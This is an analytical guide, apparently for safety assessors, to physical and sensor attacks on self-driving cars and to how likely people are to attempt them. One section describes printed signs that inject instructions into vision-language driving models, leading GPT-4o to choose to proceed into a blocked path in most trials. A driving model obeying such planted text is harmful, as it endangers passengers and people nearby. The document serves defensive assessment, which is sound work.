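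Khan and colleagues also simulated their own attack, which combined infrared light aimed at a camera with false lidar points. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and added matching clusters of lidar points at the same locations. They didn't build the equipment, and they acknowledge that the simulation leaves out haze, camera filters and the difficulty of timing the pulses. The test assumes that the attacker can already produce convincing data in both sensors, which is the hardest part. It shows that fusion software can't reject a false pedestrian if the data from both sensors are convincing.

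### Text that misleads a driving model

A model trained on pictures and language learns to connect the written word "dog" with pictures of dogs, so a label on an object can outweigh the object's appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text cut accuracy by 26% on average. When such a model also chooses a car's actions, printed words can work as instructions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls this environmental indirect prompt injection.

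In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wording and colours that would make signs change a model's driving decision. They assumed that the attacker could query the model but not see its inner workings, and knew its task and standing instructions. In one test, the model viewed a street scene through six cameras and chose a driving action. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the answer the attacker wanted 82% of the time, compared with 2% without a sign. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 51% and 33%, and their margins of error overlapped.

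The researchers then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car, under varied lighting. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the other robot and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

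The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In all six of the study's comparisons, signs with better wording in plain colours worked more often than signs with poorly chosen wording in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand the instruction.

These success rates are high, but both models are general-purpose, and newer ones may respond differently. The attack also works only if the language model influences the car's actions. A conventional detector can't follow written instructions, and a car that uses a language model only for hints about unusual scenes should be less exposed.

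Telling the model to ignore all text would be dangerous because drivers have to follow road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), which uses edited photographs of real streets, describes a model that turned right because of an advertisement in one scene and drove past a "Road Closed" sign in another. To avoid both errors, the model has to determine whether a piece of text has authority over traffic, which depends on where it is and who put it there.

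Patterns can influence these models as well. In *PhysPatch* (2025), patches designed to look like a stop sign to the models changed their answers about what the car should do next in 23% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes a white-box attack that changes a model's planned path without changing its written explanation. The main version alters the image data inside the computer, so a person on the street couldn't carry it out. It is still another reason for investigators not to treat a model's explanation as proof of why the car acted.

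### The manipulations compared

| Manipulation | Sensor affected | Conditions it needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Camera | A visible surface, a suitable angle and good enough light | Zhu and colleagues: average precision of 28, against 54 with a grey patch, on photographs |
| Vehicle camouflage | Several cameras | Control of a vehicle's whole surface | Lyu and colleagues: 51% success on photographs of a full-size car |
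| Projected image or laser | Camera | A clear line to the sign or camera; darkness for most projections | Khan and colleagues: several studies, with no common success rate |
| Suppressed lidar returns | Lidar | Continuous, accurate aim at the sensor | Sato and colleagues: at least 96% success at 60 km/h, until 20 m from the pedestrian |
| False lidar objects | Lidar | Accurate aim and a predictable firing pattern | Sato and colleagues: a vehicle at 15 km/h stopped for a false wall |
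| Mirror | Lidar | A large enough mirror at the right angle | *Seeing is Deceiving*: controlled experiments, plus tests with Autoware |
| False lidar points that shift position | Lidar and map matching | A place where false points can outweigh real landmarks | *SLAMSpoof*: errors above 4.2 m with three positioning methods |
| False radar echoes | Radar | A nearby transmitter that closely matches the radar's signal | *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*: false distance and speed in the same attack |
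| False satellite position | Satellite receiver | A nearby transmitter, and little confidence in other position sources | Khan and colleagues: two studies on fused positioning |
| Object made for several sensors | Camera, lidar and radar | A design that works on every sensor, placed in the car's path | Khan and colleagues: one experiment covering all three sensors |
| Misleading text | Camera, through a language-based model | Legible text, and a model that influences the car's actions | Burbano and colleagues: 88% to 92.5% success with GPT-4o on a small robot car |

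## Testing whether a laboratory attack works on a whole vehicle

An attack that fools a detector in photographs may not change how a car drives, because later stages of the software can correct the error, as they can with an ordinary missed detection. They can also make the error worse. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, gives the example of a false car created with lidar spoofing. To make the victim brake hard at once, the attacker must make the false car appear very close, and doing this within 5 metres is still difficult against modern lidars. But a false car farther away may work if it moves steadily towards the victim's lane, because the tracker treats it as real, the prediction software predicts that it will cut in, and the planner brakes.

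A tester can drive the same route three times, once with nothing added, once with the attack patch, and once with a plain patch of the same size for comparison. On each run, the tester records the detector's output, the planned path, the control commands and the car's movement. If the attack changes the detector's output but not the planned path, a later stage has corrected the error.

### Sign-hiding attacks on four commercial cars

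In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested stickers designed to hide traffic signs on four recent cars from top-selling US brands. They don't identify the cars but say they chose them from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave the researchers five sign-recognition functions to attack. They used three published attacks and designed each one on two public detectors, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector and function. The attack code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. In laboratory tests, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better.

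The researchers put the signs on the empty roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away, in bright afternoon light. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when it should have. They made three runs for each combination. When the signs had no stickers, every car showed them every time.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked in all three runs of the other two, which tested the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attacks were tested on models other than the ones used to design them.

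The originally reported success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The two successful attacks had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The third failed in every run, although its developers had reported a rate of 89.8% and shown it working on an unnamed commercial car.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, and one that worked every time could have a true rate as low as 37%. The combined results are more informative. All 54 runs against speed-limit signs failed, which would be unlikely if the average success rate were much above 5%, assuming the runs were independent.

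Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by the five brands on their list, although a brand's other models may use different software. The test also measured only what the dashboard displayed, so it doesn't show whether any of the cars would have driven past a stop sign.

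### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the attacks failed so often, the researchers then showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to 60 seconds, and drove the car past the place where the sign had been. In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that spot, whereas ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds.

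Such a car can register a sign in a second or less, so an attacker trying to hide one has to fool the car at every moment when it could register the sign. Making a false sign appear requires fooling it only once.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues don't know why that car's stop-sign function was so vulnerable.

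### The arithmetic of hiding and appearing

Suppose a car has n chances to register a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of success overall is

pⁿ for hiding a sign

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for making a false one appear

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, these come to about 35% and almost 100%.

Wang and colleagues' own metrics differ from this in two ways. They let the attack's success rate vary with distance, and they work out the number of chances from the car's speed. They divide the distance d at which the car normally detects the sign into r equal ranges, and measure the share of images in which the attack succeeds in each range, f₁ to fᵣ. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to register a sign, it has d / (vt) chances, or k = d / (rvt) in each range. The metrics are then

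f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fᵣᵏ for hiding

1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fᵣ)ᵏ for appearing

One of the three attacks hid a stop sign from the model it was designed on in 100% of images at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8%. A car going 30 miles an hour that needs one second to register a sign has about 2.2 opportunities to do so in the last 30 metres, and under the formula the attack has a 15% chance of success. If the car needs only half a second, this falls to about 2%. Wang and colleagues found an average chance of 6.6% over three speeds and a range of times up to one second.

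The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. One earlier paper proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the model used to design them, the hiding attack's per-image success rate was about three times the appearing attack's. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time and the appearing attack 87.6%. On other models, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

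These metrics still treat the chances as independent. Successful attacks, like ordinary misses, tend to repeat from one moment to the next, so the true success rate for hiding could be higher than the formula gives. The rate also depends on speed. Over 30 metres, a car has about 13 one-second chances to detect the sign at 5 miles an hour, but only about two at 30 miles an hour. If an attack worked 90% of the time at each chance, it would hide the sign in 24% of drives at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. The car-park test may therefore have underestimated how well hiding attacks work at normal road speeds.

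A later paper, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), found that appearing attacks can work on commercial cars. Researchers drove two production vehicles past designed patterns ten times per scenario, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a speed-limit or "Children Crossing" sign that wasn't there. This fits the arithmetic, although the attack differed from those in the car-park test. An ordinary forged sign might have worked too, so an assessor should ask what the special pattern adds.

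### Complete driving systems in simulation

Wong and colleagues tested patches on three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator. A driving agent is all the software between the sensors and the driving commands. The researchers designed the patches with full knowledge of each agent's vision model, but didn't change the agents themselves.

Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. In a comparison on TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor one designed without accounting for the simulator's lighting had any effect.

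Patches designed to steer the car fooled the models in TCP and NEAT but didn't make the car leave its lane. On a straight road, for example, TCP's model planned a path to the left, but a rule based on the next GPS target overrode that path. When the researchers switched this rule off, the car left its lane. NEAT's car still made its turn without such rules, probably because of its steering controller. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

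These safeguards did nothing to prevent the stopping attack. The researchers also didn't design their steering patches to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew the rules could look for a place where they don't apply. The tests covered only two locations, and all three agents used cameras without lidar.

An attacker who can change the pattern during the drive may do better than one with a fixed pattern. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's vehicle drove in front of the victim and displayed patches chosen to suit the attacker's route. The victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The attacker's vehicle obeyed traffic lights and stop signs, so the victim could be diverted without a crash.

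Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked only the cameras of two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Each agent's driving score was the percentage of the route it completed, reduced for every collision or traffic violation. One attack blurred the images to imitate the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser. When the researchers blurred every image, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When they blurred one image in 11, or about two a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70. Both agents also had working lidar, but it didn't prevent these failures.

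Interfuser's score generally fell less under attack than Transfuser's, and Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller. But this controller also made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, so it ran out of time after 74% of the route even without an attack. Small differences between the scores mean little, because the researchers used a single route of 1,130 metres and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one.

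Attacks may also cause some kinds of dangerous driving but not others. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on newer end-to-end driving models, using recorded drives. For one model, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a closer look at one drive, the patches caused more collisions, but none of the models drove off the road or the wrong way, so a test that measured only lane-keeping would have missed the danger.

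### Tests on physical vehicles

An attack can be tested on a real vehicle without showing whether it changes how the vehicle drives. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three path-prediction models on a full-size Audi Q8 at three intersections. Small changes to the numbers describing the car's motion, its lane and nearby road users moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. However, the Audi never followed the predicted paths. The attack also changed data inside the computer, so someone on the street couldn't carry it out. The results show that the models are sensitive to wrong inputs, but not that anyone could steer the car off course.

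Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on two small research vehicles that acted on their models' output. In one attack, a projector cast false lane lines on the road, and the steering deviated strongly. The vehicles had one camera and no defences, and moved at 1 to 2 metres a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would pass the same projection 7 to 14 times as fast, so its camera would record fewer images of it. Most of the other attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software.

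In the lidar attack by Sato and colleagues, a small vehicle hit an inflatable car. This is better evidence of physical danger because the attack came from outside the vehicle and changed how the vehicle drove. Still, none of these tests shows an outsider causing a crash in a commercial driverless car at normal road speed.

### What defences stop, and how attackers can adapt

Checking whether the sensors agree can expose an attack on just one of them. If a printed patch hides a parked van from the camera, for example, the car can still brake for the object lidar detects. An attacker who knows about the check can use an object designed to fool several sensors, or exploit the check itself. If the car stops whenever its sensors disagree, a patch that fools only the camera is enough to stop it.

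Another way to detect attacks is to check whether images are consistent over time and between cameras. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares two successive sets of images from three cameras with overlapping views. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample, but the researchers had trained it on the same three attacks. When they tried to pick out attacks as unusual images, without training on them, only the blurred images stood out. The detector might therefore miss kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

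Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated attackers didn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce in a noisy environment. This is plausible for sound and electromagnetic attacks, but a printed pattern is a real object that looks consistent from every camera and from one image to the next. Sahu and colleagues also cite Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 got past ten methods of detecting manipulated images.

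A car's memory for signs also relies on consistency over time. Because the car remembers any sign it detects, real or false, a defence against hiding needs to work only once before the car passes the sign, but a defence against false signs has to work every time.

Robust training, also called adversarial training, changes the model itself. Software designs patterns that fool the current model, adds them to the training images with the correct labels, and repeats the process as the model improves. The model gets better at resisting similar patterns, but an attacker can design a new pattern against the retrained model, or use a larger patch or a kind of change that the training didn't include. Robust training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary images, so a developer should measure its miss rate on those again.

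With a detailed map, the car can stop at a junction even if a sticker hides the stop sign, and can flag a speed limit that the map doesn't show. But it can't ignore every sign missing from the map, because road crews put up temporary ones. An attacker could exploit this by imitating a roadworks sign.

Map checks also fail if lidar spoofing gives the car a false position. *SLAMSpoof* warns that a false position could make the car ignore traffic lights. Nagata and colleagues developed a defence that compares the position from lidar with the movement recorded by the car's motion sensors. In their tests, it detected the spoofing and reduced the position error. Motion sensors drift, so this kind of check has to allow some disagreement between the two. If it allowed 10 centimetres a second, an attacker who knew the limit might move the estimated position by 2 metres in 20 seconds without triggering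 the check.

The tester should therefore run a second test of the defence, in which the attackers know how it works and design their attack to get past it. The tester should also measure how often the defence raises false alarms in normal driving, because a car that stops for every suspected attack is easy to obstruct.

### Questions to ask about an attack paper

- **Which system did the researchers attack?** It could be a single detector, a complete driving agent or a car on sale. Check which sensors it used, and whether its usual rules and emergency brakes were switched on.
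- **Whose model did they use to design the attack?** A high success rate against that same model says little about a commercial car whose model is secret.
- **What speed did the vehicle travel at?** A slow test gives the car more chances to detect a hidden sign, but also more chances to register a false one. Distance and light matter too.
- **How many trials did they run?** If an attack fails in all of 10 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 30 failures, the limit is about 10%. Look for runs with no patch and with a plain patch.
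- **What did the car do?** A wrong label, a wrong dashboard display and a wrong predicted path are all weaker evidence of danger than a car that braked, left its lane or hit something.

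## Judging when someone is likely to try

How often someone blocks, damages or deceives a self-driving car depends on what other people want, so it can change within a week even if the car stays the same. In Denver, a man has trapped Waymo cars and thrown eggs at them at least 30 times by Waymo's count, and police believe it was the same man each time, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The attacks began in September 2026, when Waymo launched its service there, and its whole fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. If the 30 attacks took two months, there was about one for every million miles the fleet drove. That rate is almost useless for estimating the risk in Phoenix, or in Denver once the man stops.

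An assessor has to consider who might want to interfere with the car, how hard it would be, and what might deter them. The best starting point is what people have already done.

### What people have done to driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel stopped dozens of Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The cone was meant to keep each car in place until someone removed it. The protests began before a state regulator voted on whether both companies could carry passengers at all hours. In a video, the group told viewers to make sure the car was empty and promised that "anyone can do it" (Fortune, 2023).

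Cuthbertson writes in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the car treats the cone as roadworks it can't pass, although neither company answered questions about this at the time. If that is right, the activists were exploiting a cautious rule, not deceiving the car's perception, since there really was a cone in front of it.

The man in Denver stops his Toyota in front of a Waymo, sets out cones around the Waymo and throws eggs at it. Cuthbertson puts the cost at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to at least $24,000 for 30 attacks, while Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* puts the total so far at about $2,000. Prosecutors declined to file charges because they saw no damage. They later began collecting evidence of possible damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*,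 but in early December the man still faced no charges.

Other attacks have been more destructive. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo and threw a firework inside. In June 2025, people spray-painted and burned Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against the US immigration agency ICE, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports that "several" were set on fire. On 11 July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a junction in East Hollywood and tore parts from it. Police arrested him, according to both that article and *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

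Some people have attacked or threatened passengers. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man in San Francisco who punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes in January 2026. He shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff said they wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The car drove off only when cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved away. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and tried to open its doors. In July 2026, Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* reported that another passenger was left helpless during an attack.

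### What the absence of spoofing shows

In these incidents, people used cones, eggs, paint, fire, their own vehicles and their bodies. The news reports don't mention a deceptive pattern or a false sensor signal in any of them. But such reports are a poor way to find spoofing, because incidents usually reach the news when someone films them or calls the police. A car that brakes for a false lidar wall looks to a bystander as if it stopped for no reason, and an attacker can remove a printed patch afterwards. The company might find the cause if it kept and examined the raw sensor data, but it has little reason to publish what it finds.

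Even a confirmed count of zero spoofing attacks would be hard to interpret. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, so a random fault that had never occurred in that distance would very likely be rare. That reasoning doesn't apply to spoofing, because the first person to build a working device might use it every day. The incidents do suggest that people who want to stop or damage a driverless car have had much easier ways to do it.

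### Taking advantage of a car that yields

People can also exploit a car's caution in ordinary traffic, without vandalising anything. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians and driverless cars would interact at crossings. He compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, they can make it give way every time.

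The pedestrian's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let b be the value of crossing at once, L the cost of being hit, and p the chance, in the pedestrian's opinion, that the car won't stop. Crossing is worth the risk if

(1 − p) × b > p × L, or p < b / (b + L)

A pedestrian who considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting will cross only if they think the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. They will wait if they believe that one human driver in 1,000 won't stop, but step out if they believe that a driverless car fails to stop once in a million times.

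Whether a pedestrian steps out depends on whether they believe the car will stop, and they may be wrong. Someone who has seen the cars stop every time on sunny afternoons may step out on a rainy night, when the detector is more likely to miss a pedestrian. The car also needs enough room to stop, as Millard-Ball points out.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an earlier summary of his argument, Millard-Ball suggests that driverless cars could become slow in dense city centres and more people could choose to walk or cycle. Cars might also cut in front of each other, since the other car can be relied on to brake. City planners could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or redesign the streets for pedestrians.

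The argument depends on people being able to tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive points out in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. People usually can with today's robotaxis. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars in US cities, and 50 mentioned the sensors as a way to recognise the cars.

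Ten of the 52 participants described people taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting them off or deliberately stepping in front of them. More described being extra cautious around the cars (19) or letting them pass (17). These counts show that both reactions occur, but not how common they are in the population. The researchers paid the participants, recruited nine of them through a Reddit forum on self-driving cars or its members' contacts, and counted what people mentioned rather than watching them in traffic. Earlier experiments reviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues also had mixed results. Pedestrians accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars in some studies, while in others automation made no difference.

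*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports more direct evidence from an online experiment, in which people bullied a self-driving car out of its right of way in a simplified driving task. When the car adapted its driving to punish this behaviour, people repeated it significantly less often. The researchers left open how such a policy would work with the fixed safety rules of a real car, which can't threaten a collision to deter bullying.

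Evidence from real roads is mostly anecdotal, such as the driver's account in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*. Changing Lanes' opinion piece *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that the bullying will spread from pedestrians to cyclists and delivery drivers.

The cars don't always yield, either. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a reporter who filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him in a week. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the cars were accelerating hard when the lights changed and making illegal U-turns. More assertive driving makes a car harder to exploit at a crossing, but not once it has stopped with someone standing against its bumper.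 People who still expect the car to stop may also be hurt.

### Rating how hard an attack would be

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes a method for rating how feasible an attack is. The assessor gives points for five things the attacker needs:

- time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out
- technical expertise
- knowledge of the system, from public information to closely guarded secrets
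- opportunity, meaning how easily and for how long the attacker can reach the target
- equipment, from ordinary tools to devices built for the purpose.

A higher total means a harder attack. In the standard's example scale, up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The standard is meant for attacks on a vehicle's electronics, so applying it to a cone goes beyond its purpose, but doing so puts different kinds of interference on one scale. The points below are estimates for a robotaxi whose software is secret.

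| What the attacker needs | Range of points | Cone on the bonnet | Altered sign | Lidar spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | 0 (under a day) | 4 (up to a month) | 17 (up to six months) |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 (none) | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 to 11 | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 3 (restricted) |
| Opportunity | 0 to 10 | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 4 (moderate) |
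| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 0 (ordinary) | 0 (ordinary) | 7 (purpose-built) |
| Total | | 1 | 11 | 37 |
| Feasibility | | High | High | Very low |

The rating for the altered sign is the least certain because it assumes that a pattern designed on public models will work on the target car. Most of the published stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. If the attacker needs several months to find one that works, the time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total to 24, which is low feasibility. An assessor should therefore write down the reason for each score. Covering the sign with a bag takes no more skill than using a cone.

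Ratings also go out of date. Suppose someone publishes instructions for lidar spoofing and a supplier starts selling the device. A competent amateur might then need a week (1 point), some skill (3), public information (0), the same opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total falls from 37 to 12, and the feasibility rating rises to high even though the car hasn't changed.

None of the five scores measures whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. Almost anyone could put a cone on a robotaxi, but very few people do.

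### Which conditions make an attempt more likely

Six conditions might make someone more likely to try: something to gain, little expense or effort, little risk of being caught, predictable routes, nobody in the car, and identical software across a fleet. The incidents support some of these much better than others.

People have targeted self-driving cars for very different reasons. Safe Street Rebel wanted publicity before a vote. The man in San Francisco seemed to be acting out of rage, and the men on e-bikes may have wanted to rob the passenger. The Denver attacker's car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers, so Jalopnik suggests he is angry about lost income. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly identified him or established his motive.

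A grievance alone is a poor predictor of who will act. About two dozen people protested peacefully in San Francisco over how regulators treat robotaxis, according to Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). Many more drivers presumably share their complaints and have never interfered with a Waymo. Motives are more useful for predicting when trouble may start. The cone campaign came before a regulator's vote, the Los Angeles fires came during mass protests, and the Denver attacks began in the month the service launched.

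Low cost is the best-supported predictor of an attack, because every attacker used something cheap or something they already had. A protester who can stop a car with a cone has no reason to spend months on a lidar attack. Attackers could turn to harder methods if developers make the simple ones ineffective, or if someone wants to cause a crash that looks like an accident.

The risk of being caught seems to matter less than the penalty. Robotaxis carry cameras on all sides, and the Denver police have pictures of the man and have traced his car, yet he has kept going. Even criminal charges don't stop everyone. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* describes a man accused of attacking four Waymos in the summer of 2025 while on release in other cases, including one over damage to a Waymo. An assessor should ask what local police and prosecutors do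 about interference that leaves no lasting damage.

Having plenty of cars nearby has mattered more than predictable routes. In Mission Local's account of one night, Safe Street Rebel members stood in the street with cones and waited for a driverless car to pass. At the time, Waymo had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets and Cruise had up to 300 at night. A fixed route would be more useful for lidar spoofing, since the attacker needs to set up equipment beside the road.

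Anyone with the app can also know where a robotaxi will go by ordering one. A group could block a dead-end street by summoning dozens of cars at once, although each order would be linked to an account and a payment record.

Some attackers prefer empty cars, but a passenger doesn't reliably deter others. Safe Street Rebel checked that nobody was inside. Several other attacks involved cars with passengers, who were sometimes the target. A passenger in one car that the Denver man egged said he didn't think the attacker had noticed him. An assessor should separate protesters, who may avoid occupied cars, from people who are angry at the passengers or want to rob them.

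A trick that fools one car is worth sharing when many others run the same software. The cone method worked on cars from two companies, and a short video was enough to teach it. The Denver attacks don't prove that it still works, because the man blocks the road with his own car and sets the cones around the Waymo, not on its bonnet. Shared software matters even more for attacks that take a long time to develop. Few people would have reason to spend six months on a pattern that fools one privately owned car, but the same pattern might fool thousands of robotaxis, though the company can also fix them all with one update.

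### Turning this into an estimate

Separate estimates for each kind of interference are better than one figure for "attacks". For each kind, the assessor can estimate how likely someone is to start and how many times that person would do it before stopping.

Suppose a driverless shuttle service is about to open on a fixed route past a taxi rank. The assessor thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a persistent attacker will start blocking the shuttles in the first year. Going by Denver, such a person might do it 30 times. That averages out to six incidents in the year, but there will probably be none, and if there are any, there may be dozens. The operator needs a plan for repeated attacks, with staff who can reach a trapped shuttle quickly and an agreement with the police, even though it may never use the plan.

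For lidar spoofing on the same route, the assessor might put the chance at well under 1 in 100, because spoofing takes expertise and months of work, while a traffic cone is free. This estimate is a judgement, with no incident data to check it against. The assessor should record what would change it, such as a published kit, a successful demonstration on a commercial car, or a threat against the operator.

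The estimates need review before a launch in a new city, a contested vote or a large protest, and after a serious crash or a popular video that explains a new trick. A quiet month after any of these is weak evidence that the risk has passed, since one determined person can try at any time.

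## Ranking the weaknesses and choosing what to do

The tests may turn up dozens of weaknesses, and a developer can't fix them all at once. To decide which comes first, an assessor can estimate how many crashes each one would cause in a million miles of driving:

encounters per million miles × chance of failure × chance that a failure causes a crash

The number of encounters should come from recordings of the area where the car will drive. Perception tests give the chance of failure. The last figure comes from replays and closed-loop tests, which account for other sensors and the distance the car has to stop. The assessor then weights the result by how badly people are likely to be hurt.

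### Two invented hazards

| | Hazard A: pedestrian stepping out at night | Hazard B: unusual barrier across the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per million miles | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that a failure causes a crash | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a crash kills or seriously injures someone | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
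| Serious crashes per million miles | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The car meets hazard A 100 times as often as hazard B, but B causes five times as many crashes. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about ten crashes a year from B and two from A. Counting only serious crashes puts A first, because hitting a pedestrian is far more dangerous than hitting a barrier. The assessor should choose the severity weights before seeing the results, since anyone who chooses them afterwards can put almost any hazard first.

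All three factors have to describe the same conditions. Suppose every failure in hazard A happens on unlit streets, where a failure causes a crash 1 time in 5. The table's figure of 1 in 10 is an average over lit and unlit streets, so the true crash rate is 0.02, twice the rate shown.

### How uncertainty can change the order

The 1 in 5 failure rate for hazard B might come from a track test in which the car failed in 2 of 10 passes. With so few passes, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate is 10% and the car meets such a barrier only once in 4 million miles, hazard B causes about 0.006 crashes per million miles, fewer than hazard A does.

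Multiplying the worst case for every factor would exaggerate the uncertainty, because three independent errors rarely all fall in the same direction. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of k either way, the product could be wrong by a factor of roughly

e^√(3 × (ln k)²)

With k = 2 for hazard A, this gives 3.3, so A's crash rate is between about 0.003 and 0.03. With k = 4 for hazard B, it gives 11, so B's rate is between about 0.005 and 0.55. If these are 95% ranges, A still has about a 1 in 8 chance of causing more crashes than B.

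More testing may take less work than fixing the wrong weakness first. If the car made another 90 passes and failed at the same rate, the range for B's failure rate would narrow to about 13% to 29%. Meanwhile, the operator can keep its cars away from known roadworks, which would do little harm if B turns out to be minor.

### Why manipulation needs its own list

Unlike fog, a trick that stops or deceives a car can become more common because the car fails. The person who found it may repeat it, and others may copy it. How often cars encounter the trick therefore depends on how likely it is to make them fail, so the assessor can't estimate the two separately.

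A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and each success inspires s more attempts on average. Ten initial attempts then lead to a total of

10 / (1 − p × s)

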